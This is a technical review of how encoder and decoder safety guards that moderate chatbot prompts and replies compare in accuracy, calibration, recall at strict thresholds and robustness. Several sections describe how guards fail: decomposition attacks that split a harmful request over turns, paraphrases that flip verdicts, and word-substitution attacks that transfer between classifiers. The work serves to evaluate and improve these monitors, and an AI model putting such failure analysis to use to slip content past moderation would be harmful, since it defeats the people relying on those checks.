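A better test of the noise theory is to train with and without the contested examples, which Jeon and colleagues also did. These are the results on the high-confidence subset:

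| Encoder | Training data | F1 | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All examples | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.688 | 0.988 |
| 150 million | Without contested examples | 0.853 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.978 |
| 400 million | All examples | 0.851 | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.993 |
| 400 million | Without contested examples | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.984 |

Dropping the contested examples raised F1 but lowered the AUC. The encoders trained on all the examples were better at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones, and a lower cut-off would probably have given them the higher F1 too. This is some evidence against the noise theory. Contested examples have unreliable labels, but they are also closest to the boundary, and a classifier trained without them has little data on where the boundary runs.

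### Harm spread over several turns

The decomposition attack in this test set splits a harmful request into four questions that look innocent separately, then asks the chat model to combine its answers. Jeon and colleagues showed their encoders only the last exchange. The 150-million-parameter encoder missed 50.6% of the harmful replies produced by this attack, compared with 30.5% of those produced by direct requests.

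The 400-million-parameter encoder missed only 11.6% of decomposition cases, its best result in four categories, which counts against the paper's conclusion that encoders have particular trouble with decomposition. The paper also concludes that larger encoders detect decomposition better, but this encoder flags nearly three times as many replies overall as the smaller one, and its lower threshold may explain most of the improvement. Comparing the two at the same false-alarm rate would separate the effect of size from that of the threshold.

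The experiment shows the effect of discarding the earlier turns, and a decoder that saw only the last exchange would lack the same information. Jeon and colleagues describe the result as a fundamental limitation of encoders, but Ettin encoders can read almost 8,000 tokens, enough for many complete conversations. Labels are also least reliable for these attacks, with agreement between the judges close to chance (a kappa of 0.095).

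### Results from developers of encoder guards

Two other comparisons come from companies that build encoder guards and so have an interest in the outcome. Zaratiana and colleagues work at Fastino Labs, which makes GLiGuard. Their most useful comparison is with WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter decoder, because GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training set with some additional labels from GPT-4.1. The two guards score almost the same, with GLiGuard averaging an F1 of 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on replies, and WildGuard averaging 88.0 and 82.4.

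The near-tie on replies comes from two large differences that cancel out:

| Test set (replies) | GLiGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | 81.1 | 84.4 |
| XSTest | 74.3 | 94.7 |

GLiGuard leads WildGuard by 20 points on SafeRLHF but trails it by 20 on XSTest, which has many hard negatives. Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that GLiGuard reacts to harmless trigger words. An encoder has access to "Python process" when it processes "kill", but that evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use the context well. Both models were trained on the same data, so the data alone can't explain the weakness, but GLiGuard's size, pretraining or read-out could.

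Unusually, GLiGuard places the names of the possible labels in the input along with the text and scores each label from that label's vector. It also predicts harm categories, and it calls a text unsafe if either the main verdict or a category indicates harm. This rule raised the average score on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7 but lowered the score on OpenAI's moderation set from 73.0 to 69.0. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rule by its average on the same benchmarks, so 87.0 is the safer figure to compare with WildGuard's.

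The second comparison, *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), tested 11 guards on 12 safety datasets. Stepanov and Smechov, who work at Knowledgator and Wordcab, developed a rival family of encoder guards, also called Opir. Their best model, built on the encoder DeBERTaV3-large, has an average macro F1 of 0.8045, while the best decoder, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron Safety Guard, has 0.8061. The paper's conclusion reports that Opir has the highest average, but its table puts Opir second.

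How Opir compares with Nemotron depends on whether the tests come from datasets Opir trained on. Its training data includes parts of the Aegis and WildGuard training sets, and four of the 12 tests come from those two sources. Opir leads on these four, averaging 0.898 to Nemotron's 0.841, but trails on the other eight, 0.758 to 0.789. Excluding the four tests therefore turns a practical tie across all 12 into a three-point lead for Nemotron, the decoder. Nemotron had its own advantage on the Aegis tests, since NVIDIA created both the model and that dataset.

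GLiGuard does much worse in its competitor's evaluation. It averages 0.691 to WildGuard's 0.765, and on SafeRLHF it trails WildGuard by 17 points (0.748 to 0.920) instead of leading by 20. This 37-point swing between evaluations is ten times the largest gap between Ettin's encoders and decoders on MNLI. The two teams may have used different splits of the data or different versions of F1.

### Whether size predicts performance

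Within a family, larger models usually do better. The Ettin encoders and decoders both improve on MNLI at every step up in size, and the largest Qwen3Guard has a slightly higher average on prompts than the smallest. In Stepanov and Smechov's table, the decoder guard PolyGuard-Qwen scores 0.790 and its smaller version 0.761.

Across model families, size predicts very little about a guard's performance. Zaratiana and colleagues compared seven guards, and the two largest, ShieldGemma (27 billion parameters) and Llama Guard 4 (12 billion), had the lowest average scores on prompts, at 69.6 and 82.5 respectively. They conclude that training data, training method and specialisation matter more than scale. Differences in how guards and benchmarks define harm probably matter too.

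Size doesn't reliably predict average score, even among encoders from one developer. Opir's smallest model has a 32-million-parameter backbone and averages 0.624. A multilingual model with under 100 million parameters averages 0.720, but a larger multilingual one built on mDeBERTaV3-base averages 0.686. The smaller multilingual model learned only to tell safe from unsafe, while the larger one also learned categories of toxicity and types of jailbreak. Opir's four encoders span 18 points from worst to best, and the best is 0.2 points behind the best decoder.

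## Calibration and recall at low false-alarm rates

F1 depends only on a guard's verdicts at one cut-off, but operators can also use the probability behind each verdict. They might block a request automatically when the guard gives it a 99% probability of being harmful, and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. This works only if the guard is right about as often as its probabilities imply, a property called calibration.

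Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N verdicts into bins of similar confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, summed over the bins m

Here |B_m| is the number of verdicts in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Confidence is the probability of the label the guard outputs, so with two labels and a cut-off of 50% it can't fall below 50%. If a guard gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and 80 are right, its ECE is 15 points. If it gives another 100 at 60% confidence and 75 are right, the ECE stays at 15 points, because underconfidence counts the same as overconfidence.

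### Calibration, ranking and the rate of alarms

A perfectly calibrated guard can be useless. Suppose 10% of requests are harmful and a guard gives every request a 10% probability of harm. It labels every request harmless with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. But its AUC is 0.5, and it catches no harmful requests.

A guard can also rank requests perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every harmful request a probability of 0.99 and every harmless one 0.90, its AUC is 1, but its ECE is about 81 points and it flags everything at the usual cut-off. The overall alarm rate is a separate measure. If 10% of requests are harmful, a guard that flags 10% at random has the right alarm rate but mostly flags harmless requests. In the test by Jeon and colleagues, one judge flagged a quarter of all replies when only about 5% seem to have been harmful.

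### How well calibrated generative guards are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of this question. They tested nine guards on 12 datasets, all of them decoders that generate their verdict as a word. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4 points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10 poor. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. Much of the Llama Guard family's overconfidence is in "safe" verdicts. On the same prompts, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

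The ranking of guards by average ECE is less solid than it looks. Two of the seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that labels everything "unsafe" with complete confidence has an ECE of 0 on them. The last column of this table leaves them out:

| Guard | ECE on prompts, seven datasets | ECE on prompts, five mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 |
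| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive version | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive version | 22.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 |

On the mixed datasets, WildGuard loses its lead and the spread between best and worst shrinks from 14 points to 5.

In the study's most quoted result, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9 points on adversarial jailbreak prompts. Overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE that high. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. The other 21.5 points or more would have to come from correct verdicts with low confidence. That would be odd for a guard that is nearly always confident elsewhere, so the two figures may not describe the same set of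 verdicts.

Liu and colleagues also found that a guard's ECE depends on which chatbot wrote the replies. For WildGuard, it ranged from 9.2 points on replies from Qwen to 37.3 on replies from Koala, an older open model. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 replies, divided among up to 15 bins. Even if a guard is perfectly calibrated, a bin with eight verdicts at 80% confidence shows an average gap of about 12 points by chance.

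### Label words and blank inputs

A generative guard's confidence depends only on the scores of two label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or "yes" and "no". If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 6% and "safe" 2%, the two-word formula produces 75% confidence in "unsafe". Another pair of label words could produce a different figure from the same activations. Liu and colleagues compared guards with different label words but didn't swap the words within a guard, so they didn't measure the size of this effect.

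One test measured how single words in the input affect confidence. Llama Guard's probability of a safe verdict fell from 75.5% for a blank input to 18.2% for the single word "unsafe". Llama Guard 3's fell from 90.5% to 53.1%, and WildGuard's from 99.5% to 92.0%. WildGuard's drop is much smaller in percentage points only because it started so close to 100%. On the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), its score moved by 2.9, compared with 2.1 to 2.9 for the three Llama Guards. WildGuard answers "yes" or "no", so the effect doesn't depend on the input word also being one of the guard's labels.

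A classifier's confidence that a reply is safe also depends on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a blank space, the Llama Guards gave "safe" an average probability of 62 to 63% after harmless prompts and 16 to 29% after harmful ones, although the blank replies were equally harmless.

### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the logit z by a constant T before turning it into a probability:

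P(harmful) = σ(z / T)

A logit of 3 gives a probability of 95%. Dividing the logit by a temperature of T = 2 reduces it to 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Developers choose T by minimising the log loss on labelled examples.

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T, so it doesn't change how the texts are ranked. A cut-off that lets through 99% of harmless texts moves from z* to z*/T, and the same harmful texts lie above it. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged) therefore stays the same, and so does the AUC. Verdicts at a 50% probability cut-off don't change either, because z and z/T have the same sign.

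Temperature scaling is guaranteed to keep texts in the same order only when there are two labels. With three, as in Qwen3Guard, the order can change. Suppose that for one text the logit of "unsafe" exceeds that of "safe" by 0.5 and that of "controversial" by 12.5, while for another text it exceeds both by 1.5. The probability of "unsafe" is 0.62 for the first text and 0.69 for the second. Dividing the logits by T = 2 changes these probabilities to 0.56 and 0.51, so the first text now ranks higher.

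Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature T on XSTest and applied it to all the datasets, which lowered the average ECE on prompts by at most 2.2 points. Temperature scaling works better when T is fitted on data similar to what the guard will classify. On WildGuard's test prompts, a temperature fitted on XSTest cut Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6 to 26.0, while one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data cut it to 19.9.

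Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the guard gives that label for a blank input, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two labels this amounts to

z' = z − z_blank

where z_blank is the logit for the blank input. The correction shifts all texts by the same amount, so it also leaves the ranking alone, but it does change verdicts. WildGuard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5% for a blank input, so its z_blank is about −5.3. After the correction it flags every text that originally had a harm probability above 0.5%.

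The results fit this account. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE from 4.4 to 0.2 and from 6.3 to 0.1 on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts. On OpenAI's moderation set, where about two thirds of the prompts are harmless, it raised the ECE from 33.8 to 58.7.

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration is the better method for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards. But on the five datasets that mix harmful and safe prompts, it helped only two guards, the original Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis Guard. Most of the apparent benefit came from flagging more prompts in datasets where every prompt is harmful. On replies, contextual calibration raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4 to 33.3.

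### Guards from 2025 and 2026

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table gives some of the results. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures ranking, and 100 is perfect. Log loss is the average of −log(probability the guard gives to the correct label), so lower is better.

| Guard | Parameters | AUPRC | ECE | Log loss |
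|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8 billion | 92.7 | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 87.3 | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 92.7 | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 90.6 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 84.1 | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 94.1 | 13.8 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 71.8 | 16.1 | 0.51 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has one of the higher ECEs in the table. Lek and colleagues counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. Its ECE is 26.9 on OpenAI's permissive moderation set and 23.5 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, but only 3.2 on XSTest replies. Much of its calibration error therefore seems to come from using a stricter definition of harm than the labels do, which makes it flag more texts without making its ranking of them worse.

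Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have nearly the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, evidently because it makes some of its mistakes with extreme confidence. A wrong verdict at 99.99% confidence adds 9.2 to the total log loss, compared with 4.6 at 99% confidence, but the two count almost equally towards the ECE.

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard appear in both studies, and their ECEs are much lower in the later one, even on the same datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 19.8 for WildGuard and 14.5 for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues report 8.0 and 7.7. Something in the procedure must account for this, so ECEs from different papers shouldn't be compared directly, and the lower figures are not evidence that guards have become better calibrated since 2024.

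Unfamiliar data remain a problem for newer guards too. *UniGuard* (2026) tests guards on policies and AI agent records in formats they were not trained on. Its 0.6-billion-parameter guard had an average ECE 35 points lower than that of a Qwen3Guard model of the same size, but its F1 was also 45 points higher. A guard whose confidence scores stay high while it makes far fewer mistakes will have a lower ECE, even if those scores are no better at indicating which answers are likely to be wrong.

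Using a second model to check whether the guard is right doesn't solve the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to do this, but their best average ECE on held-out datasets was still 20.6 points. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports a more promising result from training guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same reply. This cut ECE by up to 40%, although the training did not aim at calibration.

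### Reasoning and recall at strict thresholds

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so even a modest false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If 10,000 of a million requests are harmful, a guard with 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false-positive rate catches 7,690 of them and wrongly flags about 151,000 harmless requests. Operators who can't accept that many false alarms have to raise the cut-off, and the guard's usefulness then depends on how much recall it keeps.

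The rates in this example come from *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a guard made by fine-tuning the decoder Llama-3-8B on safety labels with written reasoning. The guard can reason before its verdict or give the verdict directly. Reasoning improved accuracy at the default cut-off, but recall with reasoning fell from 76.9% at that cut-off to 13.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without reasoning, recall at 1% was 40.0%. In the example, the guard catches 1,380 harmful requests with reasoning and 4,000 without it, with about 9,900 false alarms either way.

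Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to extreme scores. With reasoning, most probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for wrong verdicts. They interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of each verdict. For one harmless request, the probability of "unsafe" started at 0.09 and ended at 0.99. On average, it rose steadily for harmless requests that the guard eventually flagged. Once these requests score as high as harmful ones, no cut-off can separate the two groups.

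The size of the effect varies a lot. These are results for general chat models that Chegini and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, averaged over nine safety tests:

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | AUC, direct | AUC, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 54.5 | 65.8 | 0.801 | 0.733 | 21.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
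| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 | 78.9 | 0.876 | 0.855 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 0.879 | 0.882 | 36.1 | 24.1 |

Reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate in all five models, but by only about 2 percentage points in two of them. In Llama 8B, fine-tuning widened the gap between recall with and without reasoning from 2 points to 26, by raising recall without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0% and lowering recall with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8%.

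The accuracy gains in the table are also hard to interpret. In the smallest model, reasoning raised accuracy by 11 points but lowered AUC, so the verdicts improved at the default cut-off even though the model got worse at ranking harmful content above harmless content. A better cut-off for the verdicts made without reasoning might have produced much of the same gain.

Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is a noisy measure on small datasets. The Aegis test has about 126 harmless prompts, so this limit allows only one false alarm, and the result depends on the score of a single prompt. Researchers also set the cut-off on the test data, but an operator has to set it in advance, and cut-offs often fail to carry over to new data.

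Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works worse than reading the probability of the label word. At a 1% false-alarm rate, direct verdicts from the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average recall of 30.6% with label-word probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. On several datasets, stated confidence gave a recall of zero. This can happen because models tend to reuse a few round numbers. If more than 1% of harmless texts share the highest score, the only cut-off that stays within the 1% limit flags nothing.

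Chegini and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from the two modes. In Qwen2.5 32B, this gave the best accuracy (82.2%), while recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 33.0%, between the values for the two modes. In Qwen2.5 14B, recall rose to 33.9%, slightly higher than in either mode. Averaging still requires the guard to write out its reasoning, so it saves no time.

### Whether encoders are better calibrated

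Published ECEs for encoder guards are hard to find. Jeon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no earlier work had systematically compared modern encoders with decoder judges on adversarial safety classification. Comparing existing guards would also mix the effect of the backbone with that of the read-out.

There is no obvious theoretical reason for attention to affect calibration. Heads and generated words both learn from log loss. If a share p of similar texts is harmful and the model gives them all a probability q, the expected loss is

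−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = p. Training therefore favours calibrated probabilities on the training data, whatever the backbone. Overconfidence can arise when a model already classifies its training examples correctly, because it can still lower the loss by making its logits larger. It can also arise on new data, where mistakes become more common but confidence stays high.

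*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the read-out. It compares small models trained from scratch on nine text-classification datasets. Two of the classifiers use the same BERT architecture, but one predicts the label with a trained head and the other by filling in a missing word after "The label is". On the dataset the paper discusses in detail, film reviews with five grades of sentiment, the head was well calibrated with any amount of training data from 128 examples upwards. The missing-word classifier matched it only with a lot of data. Attention is identical in the two classifiers, so it can't explain the difference. The read-out might, but so might the training, because the missing-word classifier also had to learn to predict the other words of the text.

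Changing the read-out affects decoders as well. Kasa and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture either to generate the label after the text or to start from each possible label and score how well the text fits it. With little data, the second method was better calibrated on seven of the nine datasets. They did not train a decoder with a head, so the experiment can't be used to compare the two architectures with the same read-out. None of their models were pretrained, so the results may not apply to guards.

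LLaDA-Guard, the best-calibrated guard in the table by Lek and colleagues, looks at first like evidence for encoders. Its backbone fills in masked tokens and every token attends to the whole text, as in an encoder, though its developers built it to generate text. But it also has an unusual read-out. It hides parts of the text and compares how well it can restore them when the input contains the label "unsafe" and when it contains "safe":

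z = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

Lek and colleagues also had the same model predict the label directly, which lowered the average AUPRC on five datasets from 91.6 to 88.9. They didn't report the ECE of this version, so the backbone's effect on calibration is unknown. Averaging over several random choices of hidden words, another part of the read-out, also lowered the ECE.

A trained head on a decoder can be well calibrated. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) put a small head on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, which handles text and images. This guard had an ECE of 4.3 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5. A 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons before its verdict, trained on the same examples, gave 99.8% of texts a score of practically 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its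 recall, much like the one in the LeanGuard comparison. The two guards differ in backbone, training objective and reasoning as well as in read-out, so the results can't be attributed to the head alone.

Na also tested what happens when the guard with the head passes the half of cases it is least confident about to someone else. Its error rate on the remaining half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases. Na attributes this to calibration, but the result depends only on how the verdicts rank by confidence. Temperature scaling doesn't change that ranking, so the guard would have achieved the same reduction even if its ECE were 20 points.

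## Stability under rewording and transfer of adversarial errors between backbones

Rewording a text flips a guard's verdict if it moves the text's activations across the guard's decision boundary. Natural rephrasing moves them in no particular direction, while a search for wording that misleads a specific guard moves them towards that guard's boundary. The altered text transfers if it also misleads a guard that the search did not use.

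Whether a rewording flips a guard's verdict depends heavily on the direction in which it moves the text in the backbone's representation space. Suppose the space has 4,096 dimensions, a text lies 1 unit from the decision boundary, and a new wording moves it 20 units. If the direction is random, the text typically moves only 20/√4,096, or about 0.3 units, towards or away from the boundary, and the verdict almost never flips. A move straight towards the boundary needs only about 1 unit to flip it, so a guard can be stable under paraphrase and still be easy to mislead on purpose.

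### Verdicts that change under paraphrase

Pinneri and Louizos tested six decoder guards on natural rewording. They used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. A small chat model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the replies, paraphrased each one and judged whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. A reply counts as flipped if the guard gives the opposite label to at least one paraphrase that passed this check. The table shows the percentage of replies that flipped, grouped by the guard's probability that the original reply was safe. Granite Guardian is IBM's family of guards.

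| Guard | Confidently safe (75% or more) | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe (25% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25 | 83.33 | 50.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80 | 76.92 | 75.00 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.06 | 23.55 | 60.00 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.77 | 48.58 | 35.71 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58 | 50.00 | 38.90 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49 | 51.35 | 53.12 |

These rates depend on the number of paraphrases per reply, because a reply counts as flipped if any one of its paraphrases flips. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping, about 40% of replies would count as flipped.

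Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many replies are in each band, but the percentages suggest that the numbers are very uneven. A rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 replies, since a single flip among fewer would give a higher rate. A rate of 83.33% could be 5 replies out of 6. They also split the results at a probability of 50%. In that split, 59.09% of the replies that Llama Guard 3 8B labelled unsafe flipped, which requires at least 22 replies, with 13 flips. The high rates for unsafe replies may therefore rest on a few dozen cases.

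Unsafe verdicts would probably flip more often even in a good guard. If nearly all replies score as safe, some of the few low scores are accidents of wording, and a paraphrase will usually raise them. A chat model may also soften a harmful statement when rewording it. One paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The meaning changed, so the guard may have been right to change its verdict. In a standard set of sentence pairs, people had rated only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent as very similar. Keeping only Qwen's most confident acceptances raised this to 83%.

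Poor paraphrases can't explain all of the instability, though. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked 19 paraphrases of a polite refusal by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each an average safety score of at least 0.95 across prompts, but 12 of the 19 scored over 0.9 lower than the original refusal on at least one prompt.

A guard's verdict on the same text can also change when its instructions change. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), 95 to 96% of two general models' verdicts on random posts stayed the same as the moderation policy in the prompt became more detailed. Most random posts are presumably harmless, so this figure, like the low flip rates for confidently safe replies, may largely reflect easy cases.

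### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. If p₁, …, p_n are a guard's safety probabilities for the paraphrases, the training minimises

(1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|

where p̂ is a common target. The obvious target is the mean, but it pushed scores upwards, so the guards became consistent partly by calling more replies safe, and their accuracy fell. The target that worked better depends on the shape of the scores. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, p̂ is set near the 25th percentile, and if a few score as much less safe, near the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, p̂ is near the 40th percentile. The method needs no safety labels, so a guard that gives every paraphrase the same wrong verdict incurs no loss.

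The table shows each guard before and after this training. The flip rates now use a single split at 50%, and the last two columns come from BeaverTails.

| Guard | Flips among "unsafe" verdicts (%) | Flips among "safe" verdicts (%) | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 | 25.6 → 18.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 | 28.3 → 18.5 |
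| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7 → 65.3 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 | 8.7 → 12.7 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 4.7 → 8.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 | 48.3 → 44.4 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 | 48.3 → 42.3 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six guards, and the average change across all six was a gain of 1.6 points. Calibration improved in the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models but got worse in both Granite models, which had been the best calibrated.

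The effect of training on flips is less clear than the headline reduction of about 58% suggests, because that figure gives the three confidence bands equal weight. Flips among "safe" verdicts rose in five guards, and these verdicts seem to be far more common than "unsafe" ones. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest counts that match the published rates among "unsafe" verdicts are 31 flips of 39 before training and 32 of 87 after. If those are the real counts, the number of flips hardly changed, and the rate fell because the guard labelled over twice as many replies unsafe. If there were also about 1,500 "safe" verdicts each time, flips among them rose from about 19 to 44, and total flips increased.

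Training generalised unevenly to styles it hadn't included, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe replies fell in all six guards. Flips among confidently safe replies fell in three guards and rose in the other three, for example from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite Guardian 8B.

Pinneri and Louizos also suggest that calibration and consistency improve each other, partly because temperature scaling lowered flip rates within some confidence bands. In ShieldGemma 9B, the flip rate for ambiguous replies fell from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling doesn't change verdicts at a 50% cut-off, so the same replies flipped as before. The rate fell only because stable replies moved from the confident bands into the ambiguous one.

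### Robustness of encoders and decoders

Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, compared an encoder (BERT), a decoder (GPT-2) and an encoder–decoder (T5) on general language tasks, none of them harm detection. They altered the input text in eight ways, such as dropping nouns, swapping words or changing characters, without tailoring the changes to any model. GPT-2 was the most robust, followed by T5 and then BERT.

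Their robustness score is accuracy on the changed texts divided by accuracy on the originals, which favours a model with lower original accuracy. On MNLI, the sentence-pair task from the Ettin comparison, GPT-2 kept 85% of its accuracy when nouns were removed and BERT kept 83%. But BERT's original accuracy was 84.1% and GPT-2's was 81.8%, so both fell to about 70%. Some of the changes should also affect the model's answer. Without its nouns, "How can I kill a Python process?" becomes "How can I kill a?", and a guard that gives both the same score may be ignoring the object of "kill".

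Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, did test a kind of harm detection. They fine-tuned encoders and decoders on the same small datasets of hate speech, political bias and gender bias, then used two automated methods to alter texts deliberately by replacing words with near-synonyms. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that the alterations changed. These are the results for hate speech, averaged over the two methods:

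| Backbone | Type | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 110 million | 77.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 117 million | 79.8 | 46.3 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 125 million | 79.5 | 43.1 |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 340 million | 73.2 | 49.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder | 345 million | 82.3 | 41.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 355 million | 82.5 | 36.0 |

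At both sizes, GPT-2 falls between the two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. The encoders have the same attention pattern and nearly the same architecture, but RoBERTa was pretrained on more data with a revised procedure. They differ by 13 points at the larger size, so pretraining appears to matter more here than whether the backbone is an encoder or a decoder. Turbal and colleagues also conclude that encoders and decoders are about equally vulnerable, with average attack success rates of 42 to 47% over all three datasets.

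Turbal and colleagues found that first fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and the smallest GPT-2 on a related dataset made them easier to mislead in most training sequences, even when their accuracy improved. Results were more mixed for billion-parameter decoders, but the team trained those with low-rank adaptation, so size may not explain the difference.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, found a similar pattern in models shared on Hugging Face. They studied ten pairs in which one classifier was fine-tuned from another. The later model was easier to mislead in the eight pairs built on BERT-type encoders, with attack success 16.8 points higher on average, but more robust in the two pairs built on ELECTRA.

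Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA's pretraining task, spotting replaced words, prepares it for attacks that replace words. This is plausible, and it would mean that the pretraining objective affects robustness even among encoders. But two pairs are very little evidence, and nobody held the training data or the task fixed.

The test texts are a bigger problem because all of them were film or product reviews, while many of the classifiers were built for other purposes. One of the BERT-type pairs starts with a hate-speech classifier for tweets and ends with a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets. Attack success rose by over 30 points for this pair, but errors on English reviews are weak evidence of how well the detector identifies harassment.

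### Why an alteration might transfer

The simplest account of transfer involves two linear classifiers that use the same features. Let their weight vectors be w₁ and w₂, with an angle θ between them, and let both classify a text correctly. The most efficient way to mislead the first classifier is to move the text straight towards its boundary, along w₁. A move of length ε lowers the first margin by ε and the second by

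ε · (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖‖w₂‖) = ε cos θ

The share of the effect that carries over is 87% at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. At larger angles, the move pushes the second classifier further toward the correct verdict.

The second verdict flips only if ε cos θ exceeds the second margin, so transfer also depends on the size of that margin. Suppose the angle is 30 degrees and a text has a margin of 1 on the first classifier and 3 on the second. A move just long enough to flip the first verdict reduces the second margin by only 0.87, so the second verdict doesn't change. A move just long enough to flip the second verdict reduces the first margin by 2.6, which flips the first verdict too. Transfer can therefore work in one direction but not the other, even though the angle is the same in both.

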